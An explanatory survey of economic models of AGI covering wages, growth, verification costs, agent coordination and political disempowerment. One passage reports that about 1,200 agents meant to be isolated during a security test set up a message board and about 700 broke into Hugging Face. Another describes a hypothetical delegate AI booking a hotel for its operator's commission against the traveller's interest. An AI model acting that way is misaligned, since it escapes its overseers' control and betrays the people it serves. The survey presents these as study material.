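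The path of wages also depends on whether AI's abilities or the supply of compute limits automation on the way to AGI. If compute is plentiful and abilities are the limit, pay falls suddenly when AI learns the last task that only a particular group of workers could do, as in the example. If compute is the limit, automation is gradual and total wages rise throughout. If AI in the example had been able to write and check from the start but had been short of compute, wages would have risen from 0.50 to 0.71 without ever reaching 1.00.

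### Korinek and Suh's race

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) simulates four main scenarios, and in two of them wages rise and then collapse. Korinek and Suh rank tasks by complexity, measured by the compute a machine needs to do them, and assume that the maximum complexity machines can handle rises at a steady rate. In an automated task, one unit of capital does as much as one worker. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5.

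Automation makes the remaining human work more valuable, but it also pushes workers into fewer tasks, where they compete with one another. The first effect is stronger early on and the second later. With ten units of capital per worker, labour stops being scarce once machines can do 10/11, or 91 percent, of tasks. From then on a worker earns only as much as a unit of capital, although some tasks still need people.

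| Scenario | What it assumes about tasks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Complexity has no upper limit; machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks a year | Output and wages grow about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Machines can do everything within 20 years | Wages rise slightly, then collapse; growth settles at 18% a year |
| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do everything within 5 years | Wages collapse after about 3 years; growth takes off sooner |
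| Bout of automation | Machines quickly take over many tasks, but a long tail remains | Wages collapse, then start growing again around year 9 |

With Korinek and Suh's starting values, wages in both AGI scenarios end about 64 percent below their initial level. In their separate illustration where capital stays fixed at ten times labour, wages fall by about 85 percent.

Once machines can do everything, output in this model is A × (K + L), where K is capital and L is labour. This is Restrepo's formula with each worker worth one unit of capital. The final wage is A, the same as before any automation. The fall in wages is therefore compatible with Restrepo's proof that workers end up no worse off than in an economy without machines. They lose nearly two thirds of their wage, but only after scarce labour and plentiful capital had raised it.

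The distribution of task complexity is "the key differentiator" between the four scenarios, according to *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024). If the hardest human task has a finite complexity, machines eventually reach it and wages collapse, however much people save. Korinek and Suh defend this assumption by pointing out that the brain's computing capacity is finite. If complexity has no upper limit, the outcome depends on a race between automation and saving. Their equations and parameters give these long-run results:

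| Remaining tasks automated each year | Wage growth | Labour share |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 57% |
| 5% | 10% | 29% |
| 9% | 18% | Tends to zero |
| 12% | 12% | Tends to zero |
| 15% | 6% | Tends to zero |
| More than 18% | None | Tends to zero |

Faster automation helps workers up to 9 percent a year and hurts them beyond that. Between 9 and 18 percent, wages keep growing but more slowly than output. (Korinek and Suh write that the labour share tends to one in this range, which must be a slip, because their own growth rates imply zero.)

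These numbers require society to save 56 percent of its output. If it saved 25 percent, capital could grow by only 2.5 percent a year under the same equations, and wages would stop growing once machines took over more than 2.5 percent of the remaining tasks annually. So if people keep saving as they do now, much slower automation than the table suggests would be enough to stop wage growth.

Korinek and Suh also add a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals, which receives 10 percent of income. Even in the business-as-usual scenario, wages then peak after about 10 years, and labour stops being scarce after 25. Automation always outpaces capital accumulation in the end, because the fixed resource limits how much capital can grow.

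A government could slow automation to the pace that is best for wages. In the baseline AGI scenario, it would have to start around year 14, and wages would then keep growing instead of collapsing. This would reduce output only slightly at first, but eventually the economy would produce only a small fraction of what it could have.

### RAND's Tool World and Agent World

In the RAND report *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, Sytsma (2025) estimates what an economy would gain by letting AI replace people instead of only assisting them. The report compares a Tool World, where AI helps human researchers, with an Agent World, where AI systems also work on their own and can multiply.

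GDP in both worlds depends on capital, labour and technology. Research improves technology, but it gets harder as knowledge grows. In Tool World, AI makes each human researcher 10 to 90 percent more productive. In Agent World, each AI agent does the work of 1 to 10 people in production and 1 to 20 in research. The number of agents depends on how much compute the economy buys and how many agents each unit of compute can run. From some year between 2026 and 2030, the number of agents can also grow faster than the hardware as compute gets cheaper. Sytsma ran 1,000 simulations of 2025 to 2045, each with randomly chosen values for the uncertain parameters.

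| | Mean annual growth | Median annual growth | Mean GDP in 2045, relative to baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline without AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

Agent World grows 3.8 percentage points faster on average, and its economy ends up about 3.6 times as large as Tool World's. A few simulations with explosive growth pull these averages up. At the median growth rates, Agent World would end up only about 1.7 times as large. Tool World grows faster in about 2 percent of the simulations, where agents are inefficient and short of compute.

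The number of agents per unit of compute explains more of the difference than any other parameter. Sytsma varies it a thousandfold and calls the range "highly speculative", so the simulations mostly show how strongly the results depend on an unknown value.

The comparison also makes tools look weaker than they are. AI in Tool World speeds up research but not ordinary work, so a lawyer who reviews contracts twice as fast would not directly raise GDP. Tool World's economy is only 3 percent larger than the baseline after 20 years, whereas Korinek and colleagues' substantial scenario, in which AI fully automates three quarters of the tasks it performs, adds 8.3 percent by 2030. Agent World has no accidents, unemployment or political resistance. Sytsma calls its faster growth "unsurprising", because by definition the human population limits growth only in Tool World.

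Sytsma then calculates that Tool World's safety would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times one year's GDP to make up for its slower growth, depending on how much society dislikes risk. If the difference in growth continued after 2045, the range would be 2.4 to 7.7 times. Anyone who sees a substantial risk of catastrophe in Agent World could easily think safety is worth that much.

The report has no results for wages or inequality, but its equations imply that people's share of income falls as agents do a larger share of the work. Labour always receives 65 percent of national income, and agents count as labour. If agents did nine times as much work as people, people would earn a tenth of that 65 percent, or 6.5 percent of national income.

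### Steady growth or an explosion

Automated research makes growth faster in all these models, but not always explosive. In Restrepo's version, output grows at the rate

growth of output = growth of compute × (1 + 1/β)

where β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If compute grew by 20 percent a year and β were 2 (both invented), output would grow by 30 percent a year indefinitely. It couldn't accelerate further, because he assumes that compute grows at a constant rate.

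Growth can accelerate if better AI software provides more AI researchers, who then improve the software. When the research effort is proportional to the quality of the software, S,

growth of S = c × S^(λ − β)

Here c is a constant and λ measures how much extra researchers speed up progress. Growth slows down if λ is smaller than β and is steady if the two are equal. If λ is larger, S reaches infinity on a definite date. If software improves by 50 percent a year at the start, that date would be four years away when λ exceeds β by 0.5, and 20 years away when it exceeds β by 0.1.

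According to *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026), researchers who use this equation treat infinity as the point where the model breaks down, not as a forecast of infinite progress. A formula of the same type, fitted in 1960 to world population data, gave an infinite population for November 2026.

Growth can become explosive even if software research alone fails this test. Davidson and colleagues also include the other sectors whose research benefits from better software, and the extra research that a richer economy can pay for. Growth becomes explosive if all these feedback loops together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. They find that bottleneck tasks don't prevent this as long as automation advances fast enough.

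Korinek and Suh give a simple condition for a similar model. Growth explodes when

Γ / ((1 − Φ) × (1 − θ)) > 1

Γ is the automated share of research, Φ is the automated share of production, and 1 − θ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If AI does half of all research and 1 − θ is 3, growth explodes once AI does more than 83 percent of production. Wages then rise without limit, because better technology makes even workers AI could replace more productive. But the condition leaves out land, minerals and energy, which Korinek and Suh expect to limit growth eventually.

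Trammell and Korinek survey such models and find that fully automating production would by itself raise growth dramatically and lower the labour share, while automating research alone might not. Wages could rise or fall, depending partly on how important natural resources are.

Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* questions an assumption behind most of these results, that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion. If some experiments have to wait for the results of others, a billion AI researchers may not be much faster than a million. Its author still thinks automated research would probably lead to an explosion, though perhaps later. The economist William Nordhaus has proposed tests for whether growth is already accelerating toward such an explosion.

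### What the models leave unchanged

Critics object that these models change what AI can do but leave most of the rest of today's economy as it is. In Restrepo's model, nearly all income goes to the owners of compute. Their ownership depends on a state that records and enforces it, and the model includes no reason for a state to keep protecting people who contribute almost nothing to output.

Korinek and Suh model a single household that owns all the capital, so it gets richer even as its wages collapse. If AI systems owned assets and had goals of their own, they would spend part of the output on those goals. Growth of 18 percent a year might then add little to human consumption.

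Economists also usually take people's preferences as given. AI systems much more capable than people might change what people want, much as parents shape the wishes of a five-year-old. Basic economic categories also become unclear. In Sytsma's equations, AI agents' work counts as labour, but firms get more agents by buying capital. An AI system that can copy itself or merge with another is also hard to count as one worker or one firm.

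The critics calculate that if an analysis relied on ten such assumptions, each with a 60 percent chance of being right, the chance that all ten were right would be only 0.6 percent. The calculation is too pessimistic, because the assumptions probably aren't independent, and a conclusion may still hold if several of them are wrong.

Economists' best reply is that a model with stated assumptions shows which of them the result depends on. When Korinek and Suh remove the upper limit on task complexity, wages can grow instead of collapsing, and when they add scarce minerals, wages fall again. A verbal argument rarely makes this so clear. Critics of the economic mainstream use such results too. Nottingham points out in *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?* that Kulveit and his co-authors based the only chart in *Gradual Disempowerment*, their account of how people might lose influence,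 on the baseline AGI scenario.

Economists can also build some of the critics' concerns into a model. Suppose AI systems own 90 percent of the compute in the economy that produces 1,000 reports a day. Output, wages and the labour share stay the same, but people's total income falls from 1,000 reports to 164. Any claim that people would be rich therefore depends on who owns the compute, even though the prediction about wages doesn't.

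This reply works only for assumptions that somebody has thought to vary. Restrepo's equations contain no term for property rights, so changing their parameters can't show how much his results depend on those rights. His proof that workers can't lose as a group also assumes that the AGI economy wouldn't interfere with a zone that had no AGI. The critics accept a narrow model if its author states its limits, as Sytsma does in assuming that AI agents work for human benefit, but they object when people treat the result as a forecast. A figure like 3.8 percentage points is easy to repeat without the conditions it depends on.

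Changing preferences are a harder problem. Economists normally judge whether people are better off by how well they can satisfy their preferences. If AI systems shape those preferences, people could get more of what they want without being better off. Adding another parameter wouldn't settle which preferences should count.

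## Modelling people and AI agents who work together

The models so far leave out the cost of checking AI's work. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) build a theory around this cost in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. The cost of having AI do a task falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. Checking the work depends on people's time and experience, so they expect its cost to fall much more slowly. Agents would then do a growing amount of work that nobody can afford to check.

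They sort work by these two costs:

| | Affordable to verify | Too costly to verify |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| **Hard to automate** | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

They argue that chatbots, image generators and tools that write short pieces of code spread early because a person can judge the result in seconds. A project that takes an agent a month is harder to judge, and may fall in the Runaway Risk Zone.

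### Why a firm might skip the checking

An invented example shows why a firm can save money by using an AI agent without checking its work. A worker does a job correctly for $20. The agent makes a serious mistake in one job out of ten, and each mistake does $200 of harm, so the expected harm is $20 a job. For $15 a job, a person can check the agent's work and catch every mistake. But the firm pays for only a tenth of the harm, or $2 a job on average, and customers and others bear the rest.

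| What the agent costs per job | Cheapest choice for the firm | Cheapest choice for society |
|---|---|---|
| More than $18 | Worker | Worker |
| $5 to $18 | Unchecked agent | Worker |
| Less than $5 | Unchecked agent | Checked agent |

As AI gets cheaper, this firm gives more jobs to unchecked agents but never starts checking them. It would start if it had to pay for more than three quarters of the harm, or if checking cost less than $2.

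Catalini and colleagues call the harm that firms pass on to others a "Trojan Horse" externality. If this harm builds up, they expect a *Hollow Economy*, where measured output grows explosively but less and less of it does what people wanted. They also expect people to get worse at checking AI's work, because automating entry-level work removes the jobs in which future experts learn, and today's experts help train their replacements by writing down what they know.

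Using AI to check AI may not solve this, because copies of one model can miss the same mistakes, much as the simulated experts on a panel share errors.

The alternative is an *Augmented Economy*, where verification keeps up with what agents can do. Catalini and colleagues recommend tools for observing agents, simulated practice to train people, reliable records of where information came from, and liability rules that make firms pay for the harm they cause. Some companies might sell guaranteed results and insure customers against mistakes. In the example, better tools would reduce the $15 and liability rules would raise the firm's $2. Liability works less well when the harm exceeds what the firm owns or when nobody can trace the harm to a particular agent.

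The theory is weakest where it assumes that verification takes human time. A computer can check a formal mathematical proof without anyone reading it, and a factory can test a part automatically. Human checking would limit the economy less as more kinds of work gained reliable automatic tests.

### Code review at a company that doubled its output

Software is a good place to test the theory, because companies record both the work and the checking. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of doubling engineers' output within a year, measured in merged pull requests (proposed code changes that the company has accepted). *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026.

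| | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

The company's number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold. Together with the shares in the table, this implies that people reviewed about 2.4 times as many changes as before and commented on about 1.7 times as many. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, but approved about twice as many as before without commenting.

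This fits the prediction that human checking can't keep up with AI's output. But He and colleagues did not find evidence of hidden damage. The share of changes that reversed earlier ones stayed flat, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Bug fixes grew faster than other changes, but the researchers can't tell whether those fixes repaired old faults or new ones. Their measures also would not detect a slow decline in how well people understand the code.

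The study also doesn't show that the company passed costs on to others. The company has to maintain its own code, so it may have decided that many human reviews weren't worth the time. About half of all pull requests got silent approval throughout the study, which suggests that some of the lost reviews had been a formality.

AI's share of the doubling is also uncertain. He and colleagues compared developers before and after they started using AI, relative to coworkers in the same months, and estimated a gain of about 1.5 times. The rest of the increase reached all developers at once and may have had other causes. Developers chose when to adopt AI, and the company put no limit on AI spending, so most firms would probably see a smaller gain.

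Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on Claude Code, the main coding agent, rose from $42 to $856 per developer. Spending per pull request rose more than tenfold, though AI was probably doing much more of the work in each one by the end of that period.

### Why more code led to few extra releases

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the effects of AI all the way to finished software. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, and matched each AI user with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier. These are the combined effects of automatic code completion, agents that work alongside a developer and agents that work alone:

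| Output per developer | Compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180 percent but releases by only 30 percent. Demirer and colleagues say the gap arises because people still have to review code and prepare releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human effort at the next stage, so more code is of little use without more human work.

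A simplified version of their model shows how strong this limit is. Suppose, as an invented example, that writing code and later human work each make up half the cost of a release. If human work stays the same, 2.8 times as much code raises output by 24 percent, and unlimited code raises it by only 26 percent. With the elasticity of 0.5 that Korinek and colleagues use, the gains would be 47 and 100 percent.

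But the estimate of 0.25 comes from the gap it is supposed to explain, so it can't show that human work causes that gap. AI may write longer code and save changes more often, in which case lines and commits exaggerate how much extra work it does. Each release may also contain more than before. Some projects may not be ready yet, and others may be experiments that nobody planned to release.

Lack of demand could matter too. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in three of the four app marketplaces they studied, but no increase in total use during the apps' first three months. More of the new apps failed to attract even a modest audience. They may be poor, or users may need time to find them, but we can't tell which from the data. The study also leaves out most software that companies build for their own use.

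Results from He and colleagues suggest that review alone doesn't explain the gap. At the company they studied, the share of pull requests that developers merged fell only from 91 to 85 percent, so most of the extra changes got through. Deciding what to build and finding people who want it may limit software output at least as much as checking code does. Demirer and colleagues expect the limits to ease if AI writes code that needs less review or takes over later stages.

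### Competence and coordination

A firm's output also depends on how well its workers work together. In *The Economics of Intelligence*, a Google DeepMind essay, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) argue that tests of single AI systems do not measure this. They distinguish *competence*, or skill at particular tasks, from *coordination*, the ability to work with others. Their companion paper, *Organizing Intelligence*, contains the mathematics.

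Higher competence lets a firm of any size produce more. Coordination determines how large a firm can grow before meetings, misunderstandings and conflicting goals cancel out the gains from dividing up the work. In the paper's main example, the best size for a firm is

best size = 1.75 / (1 − average coordination) − 1

A firm has 6 workers when coordination is 0.75, 34 when it is 0.95, and 174 when it is 0.99. At 1 or above, a larger firm always produces more per worker. Imas and colleagues call AI with coordination above 1 *supercooperative*. They admit the formula is a little "ad hoc".

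The example has six coders, six writers and two coordinators. Coders and writers score 9 at their own skill and 1 at the other. Because the product requires both skills, a coder or writer working alone has an overall competence of 1.8, while a balanced team reaches 5. Coordinators are poor at both skills but help everyone else work together.

Firms can then run copies of an AI system at a cost of 1 each. They sell either to a large market that buys any amount at the going price or to a small one whose demand is eventually met.

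| AI's abilities | AI firms | Coders and writers | Coordinators |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | None | Earn 4.15 | Earn 2.41 |
| Minimal AGI: matches the average person working alone | About 7 copies each | Earn 2.90 | Earn 1.30 |
| Supercompetent: beats everyone at both skills | About 7 copies each | Earn 0.39 | Earn 0.48 |
| Supercooperative, with ordinary skills | One giant firm in the large market | All employed in the small market | Some unemployed |
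| Superintelligence: beats everyone at everything and is supercooperative | One giant firm in the large market | All employed in the small market | Unemployed |

"Minimal AGI" is a lower standard here than doing most jobs as well as the people who hold them. Copies of one AI system share the same weaknesses, so balanced human teams still produce more per worker. However, firms can make as many copies as they like, which lowers the price of output by about a third. All fourteen people keep their jobs but earn much less.

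Imas generalizes from this work, predicting that AI's effects "will likely show up in wages before market structure or employment". That order depends on how far pay can fall. In the example, people accept any wage above 0.25, so wages can fall a long way. Korinek and colleagues assume that wages adjust slowly, and in their extreme scenario many cognitive workers lose their jobs while pay falls only moderately.

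When Imas and colleagues raise the lowest acceptable wage from 0.25 to 1, AI can put all twelve coders and writers out of work. If AI coordinates well and its competence rises slowly, mixed firms replace them gradually. If its competence is fixed at 4 and its coordination improves, all twelve keep their jobs until coordination reaches about 0.85. An AI firm can then produce as much per copy as a human team does per worker, and all twelve lose their jobs at once.

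The giant firm in this model makes no profit because Imas and colleagues assume that an outsider could always offer to replace the whole industry if doing so left nobody worse off, which keeps prices down. A real firm of that size might own the chips or data that a challenger would need, and could then charge more. The firm in the model also needs no people to check its work. If people had to check a fixed share of it, the firm would have to hire more of them as it grew, and the limits on human coordination would apply again.

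Imas and colleagues say that present AI systems coordinate poorly. They cite studies in which groups of AI agents failed at 41 to 87 percent of tasks, and in which adding agents made planning worse. They also describe an incident from July 2026, when about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated set up a message board during a security test. About 700 of them then broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. They treat this as a coordination failure because the agents didn't do their assigned tasks properly. The incident could equally show that agents can coordinate on a large scale for a purpose their developer never intended.

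### From human workers to independent AI producers

*Socio-Economic Model of AI Agents* (Qian and Liu, 2025) is more optimistic about large groups of agents. It presents five models of an economy with a fixed workforce and fixed resources, adding features step by step.

Model 1 has only people. Output depends on the number of workers (N), the resources they use (R_H) and their efficiency (φ_H):

human output = φ_H × N^0.586 × R_H^0.414

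In model 2, AI takes some of the resources and makes people more productive. It multiplies human output by

1 + 0.55 × (effective AI resources / human resources)^0.35

Model 4 instead treats AI agents as separate producers. They have their own version of the human formula, with the number of agents (A) in place of the number of workers, and total output is the sum of what they and people produce. Model 3 adds network effects to model 2 by multiplying all output by 1 + 0.07 × (A/N)². Model 5 adds them to model 4 by applying the same multiplier to the AI agents' output only.

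Qian and Liu base their numbers mostly on Chinese data. After five years there are 770 million workers and 174.5 million agents, and AI's progress makes its resources 10 percent more effective. AI gets 15 percent of resources in models 2 and 3, and 5 percent in models 4 and 5. The equations then give:

| Model | What AI does | Output (people alone = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | 100 |
| 2 | Helps people | 122.5 |
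| 3 | Helps people, with network effects | 122.9 |
| 4 | Produces independently | 165.3 |
| 5 | Produces independently, with network effects | 165.6 |

In model 2, people would produce 93.5 with the resources they have left, but AI's help multiplies this by 1.31. In model 4, people produce 97.9 and agents add 67.4 with just 5 percent of the resources.

The agents do so well because Qian and Liu make them more than five times as efficient as people. They calculated human efficiency from China's GDP in 2010, applied it to 2019, and credited AI agents with all the remaining output. That remainder was more than 40 percent of China's GDP in 2019, before generative AI was in wide use. Most of it presumably came from ordinary improvements in technology, skills and management. If agents were only as efficient as people, model 4 would give about 110.5, less than model 2. The finding that independent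 AI produces more than AI that helps people therefore depends on this calibration.

Qian and Liu also report that network effects produce growth "far exceeding the simple sum of individual contributions". But with their main numbers, the effects add less than half a percent after five years and less than one percent after 20. They could add at most 7 percent if there were one agent per worker, and that figure comes from research on LinkedIn's human users. The multiplier also can't fall below one, so in their model adding agents never causes the confusion that Imas and colleagues describe.

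### Do AI agents form an economy of their own?

All these models assume how agents behave towards one another. Zhang and Shang (2026), in *AI Agent Economics*, tested this behaviour using language models from the GPT and DeepSeek families. They ran 24 small worlds, each with six identical agents and a limit of 25 days. Agents started with 38 units of energy, used 3 a day plus a little more each time they called the model, and dropped out when they had none left. They could gain energy by solving three cybersecurity puzzles a day, which a program checked. They could also send messages, give energy away, vote and run for office, but Zhang and Shang gave them no economic or social strategy.

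In a separate world with no paid work, the agents talked and held elections but never gave one another energy. In the 12 worlds of the main experiment, where work was available, they made 86 energy transfers. Some were loans, and others kept an agent from running out. Agents also promised work in return for votes.

In half the worlds of the main experiment, an elected leader decided who got the work. In the other half, the elected leader had no power and the system assigned work at random. Inequality in work and energy was 0.085 higher under leaders with real power, on a scale where 0 means complete equality. But work also went unassigned on fewer days under these leaders, and the longest periods an agent went without work were shorter.

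Zhang and Shang also ran four worlds in which running out of energy had no consequences. Transfers fell to one, from 41 in comparable worlds, but agents kept competing for office and for control over who got the work.

Agents found uses for the tools in their worlds that nobody had suggested, such as trading votes for work. But these results don't show that agents invent institutions from nothing, because the worlds came with elections, votes and a way to transfer energy, and the models had learned from human writing full of loans and political bargains.

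The experiment is also small. The comparison of leaders has only six worlds on each side, and its p-value is exactly at the limit that Zhang and Shang had set. Only one world had no work. In the main experiment, agents lasted an average of 11 days and lived mostly on the energy they started with. Agents in an economy that could support itself might behave differently.

### When an agent chooses on someone's behalf

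Agents that bargain for people raise a problem for one of economists' main arguments for markets. The First Fundamental Theorem of Welfare Economics shows that, under certain conditions, a competitive market is efficient, meaning that no change could make someone better off without making someone else worse off. The conditions include complete markets, buyers and sellers who can't influence prices, and no side effects that prices don't reflect. Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, points out that the theorem also assumes that whoever makes a choice is the one whose welfare counts.

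Perrier gives AI four possible roles:

| Role | What the AI does | Does its own welfare count? |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Carries out a fixed function | No |
| Delegate | Chooses for someone else, the *principal* | No |
| Agent | Makes its own economic decisions | Yes, because it directs itself |
| Welfare subject | May or may not make decisions | Yes, because it may be conscious or able to feel |

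Perrier uses "agent" more narrowly than usual. Most of today's AI agents would be delegates in his terms, and he doesn't claim that any current system has welfare.

A delegate causes trouble when its objective differs from its principal's welfare. Perrier defines the gap as

D = U − W

where U is how highly the delegate rates an outcome and W is what the outcome is worth to the principal, measured on the same scale. Suppose a traveller's AI delegate can book hotel A, worth 100 to the traveller after paying the bill, or hotel B, worth 80. B pays a commission to the company that runs the delegate, so the delegate rates B at 110 and A at 100. It books B, with a gap of 30, and the traveller loses 20. Hotels may compete fiercely on price, but the market still gives the traveller the wrong room. If the delegate hands the job to another one that rates B a further 10 points higher, the gap grows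 to 40.

Perrier proves that the theorem still holds if society settles whose welfare counts before trading starts and the cost of each delegate's gap falls on its principal's budget. The result also requires that important rights, such as a person's right to make certain decisions, have a price or stay fixed, and that institutions deal with manipulation and verification. The usual proof then works once these rights are added to the list of goods. If all AI systems are tools, the result reduces to the original theorem.

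The proof doesn't make these conditions easier to meet. Nobody can put a price on a delegate's gap without knowing that it exists, and a traveller who never hears about hotel A has no reason to complain. This is the verification problem again, and it gets worse as people delegate choices they understand less well.

Whether an outcome is efficient can also depend on whose welfare counts. If an AI system has no welfare, the only costs of running it around the clock are electricity and hardware wear. But if the system does have welfare, that schedule might be inefficient, because a shorter one would benefit the AI more than it would harm anyone else.

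Perrier compares only outcomes under the same institutions, so his theorem can't show whether people would be better off with different rules about what AI may decide for them. An efficient outcome can also be extremely unequal. If one person owned all the AI systems and everyone else had almost nothing, the economy could still meet every condition of the theorem.

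## Adding ownership, government and political voice

Whether someone who owned every AI system would share anything with everyone else is a political question. The models so far take property rights and tax collection as given, but several writers object that these depend on the economy. States need people to work, pay taxes and fight, and firms need workers, so states and firms have reasons to look after people even when their leaders aren't generous. If AI does most of the work, those reasons weaken.

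### Three accounts of how people lose influence

*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and his co-authors, gives the broadest account. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems depend on human labour and judgment. In this account, AI removes that dependence, and votes and purchases then have less effect too. This can happen without any AI system rebelling or anyone planning it.

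Drago and Laine (2025) compare AI with oil in *The Intelligence Curse*. A government funded by oil gains little by educating its citizens. Drago and Laine expect governments and companies that live on income from AI to have even less reason to invest in people, because AI doesn't run out and could also replace officials and soldiers.

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the Oxford economist Carvalho explores a worst case, which he calls a "tail risk". His model is a verbal argument with no equations.

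| Step | *Gradual Disempowerment* | Intelligence curse | Carvalho |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI replaces people | As workers, decision-makers and creators of culture | As workers, and so as a source of taxes and profits | As workers, professionals and soldiers |
| A tie breaks | Institutions can run without people | Investing in people no longer pays | Elites no longer need other people or fear unrest |
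| Institutions change | Competition favours those that rely more on AI | States and firms cut schools, wages and welfare | Elites undo public education, welfare and democracy |
| People can't reverse it | Losing influence in one area weakens it in others | People have no money to bargain with, and AI makes revolt hopeless | Surveillance suppresses protest and virtual worlds distract people |
| Result | Humanity permanently loses influence | Most people depend on charity | A small elite abandons everyone else |

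The accounts differ over who ends up in charge. Carvalho describes a human elite, and Drago and Laine expect people to control the most powerful organisations at least for a while. In Jedlička's summary of *Gradual Disempowerment*, AI may run an effective bureaucracy with no democratic participation. Evidence about how elites behave is therefore a less direct test of *Gradual Disempowerment* than of the other two accounts.

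Carvalho also describes how a state could lose its tax base. A family that owns a car factory and spends the profits on food, clothes and gardeners pays tax at several points. If the family converts the factory to make robots, and the robots grow its food and run its house, there are no sales left to tax. A government could still tax the land and the robots, but it would need the power to collect from their owners.

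Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, likewise warn that AI may erode both main tax bases, labour income and human consumption. They think consumption taxes could be the main source of revenue at first. Carvalho expects such taxes to raise little if most people have no jobs and little to spend. The owners of AI would still pay tax on what they consume, but in a fast-growing economy they have good reason to invest most of their income instead.

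Another of Carvalho's mechanisms is a collapse in human skills. When Google DeepMind's coding system went from beating half the participants in programming contests to beating 85 percent, learning to code became less attractive to students. If fewer people learn, the same system will beat a larger share of the next generation without improving.

### Oil states and their citizens

Oil states are the closest historical test of the claim that governments neglect people whose taxes they don't need. Drago and Laine quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Between 1995 and 2014, both countries earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources, and a single autocrat had ruled each country since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant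 deaths fell only from 263 to 109.

Resource income, which was about the same, can't explain the difference. Eibl and Hertog point to rulers' fear of revolt, and Oman's sultan was fighting a rebellion when he took power in 1970. A government that doesn't need its citizens' taxes may therefore still look after them if it fears them. This means the intelligence curse argument depends heavily on its later claim that AI makes revolt hopeless. Drago and Laine defend this claim by citing surveillance and cheap autonomous drones, and add that rulers can withdraw welfare once a threat has passed.

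Norway is the usual counterexample. Its oil fund held more than $1.7 trillion in 2025, or over $300,000 per person, and its people are among the best off in the world. It was a stable democracy with a capable civil service long before it found oil. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those with fairly strong democracies did not. This is encouraging for countries that are democratic before AGI arrives. But oil provides only about 30 percent of the state's revenue in Norway, and most of the rest depends on people who work, so Norway's experience isn't evidence of how a democracy would act if it no longer needed their work.

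Political scientists also disagree about whether oil causes autocracy. Michael Ross reported in 2001 that oil exporters tended to be less democratic than otherwise similar countries. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo replied in 2011 that such comparisons confuse the effects of oil with older differences between countries. They followed individual countries over many decades and found that growing resource income didn't generally make them more authoritarian. Ross and Jørgen Andersen answered that the effect appears only after the 1970s, when governments took over oil production from foreign companies and kept much more of the profit. If they are right, a country whose AI profits go to private companies may not behave like an oil state.

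AI companies can also move their profits abroad, whereas oil stays where it is. Carvalho expects US companies to charge their foreign subsidiaries for intellectual property held in tax havens, leaving other governments to collect little tax from them. Those governments would then need more of their revenue to come from citizens, who would have less income to tax. In 2022, corporate taxes made up only 11.5 percent of the average government's revenue in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. For many countries, the more likely danger is that the government can't afford welfare, even if it wants to provide it.

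### Why elites extended the vote

Carvalho's argument about democracy draws on a theory by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson that European elites gave workers the vote because they feared revolution. According to the theory, the vote gave workers a lasting say, whereas a promise to help the poor was not enough because elites could break it once the unrest died down. Carvalho infers that elites would stop supporting democracy if AI made strikes harmless and revolts easy to suppress.

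Britain fits the theory fairly well. Parliament extended the vote in 1832 after serious riots. In 1867, a year after crowds demanding reform broke into Hyde Park, it increased the number of voters from about 1.4 million to 2.5 million. But other economists attribute the same reforms to competition within the elite. Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico argue that many wealthy people wanted a larger electorate so that politicians would spend money on public services, such as clean water in crowded cities, rather than on favours for a few. Humberto Llavador and Robert Oxoby argue that landowners and industrialists each extended the vote to groups they expected to support them.

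If fear was decisive, a government with robot police has little reason to keep holding elections. If rivalry was decisive, elections could survive as long as powerful groups disagree and want public support. Carvalho accepts that citizens may have to rely on such rivalry, but worries that AI could unite the interests of a narrow elite.

People have rarely gained power just because others depended on their work. Feudal lords depended on peasants, and slaveholders on slaves. From 1890, southern US states took the vote away from most black citizens while landowners still relied on them to pick cotton. Workers' power seems to depend on whether they can refuse to work without being crushed, so a scenario needs to track their freedom to organise as well as demand for their labour.

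People also don't always need economic value to receive support. In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) point out that nearly every developed country makes large payments to people whose labour employers don't value much, especially the elderly. In the US, poverty among older people fell from 30 to 13 percent between 1967 and 2000, and Carvalho cites research that attributes the whole improvement to higher public pensions.

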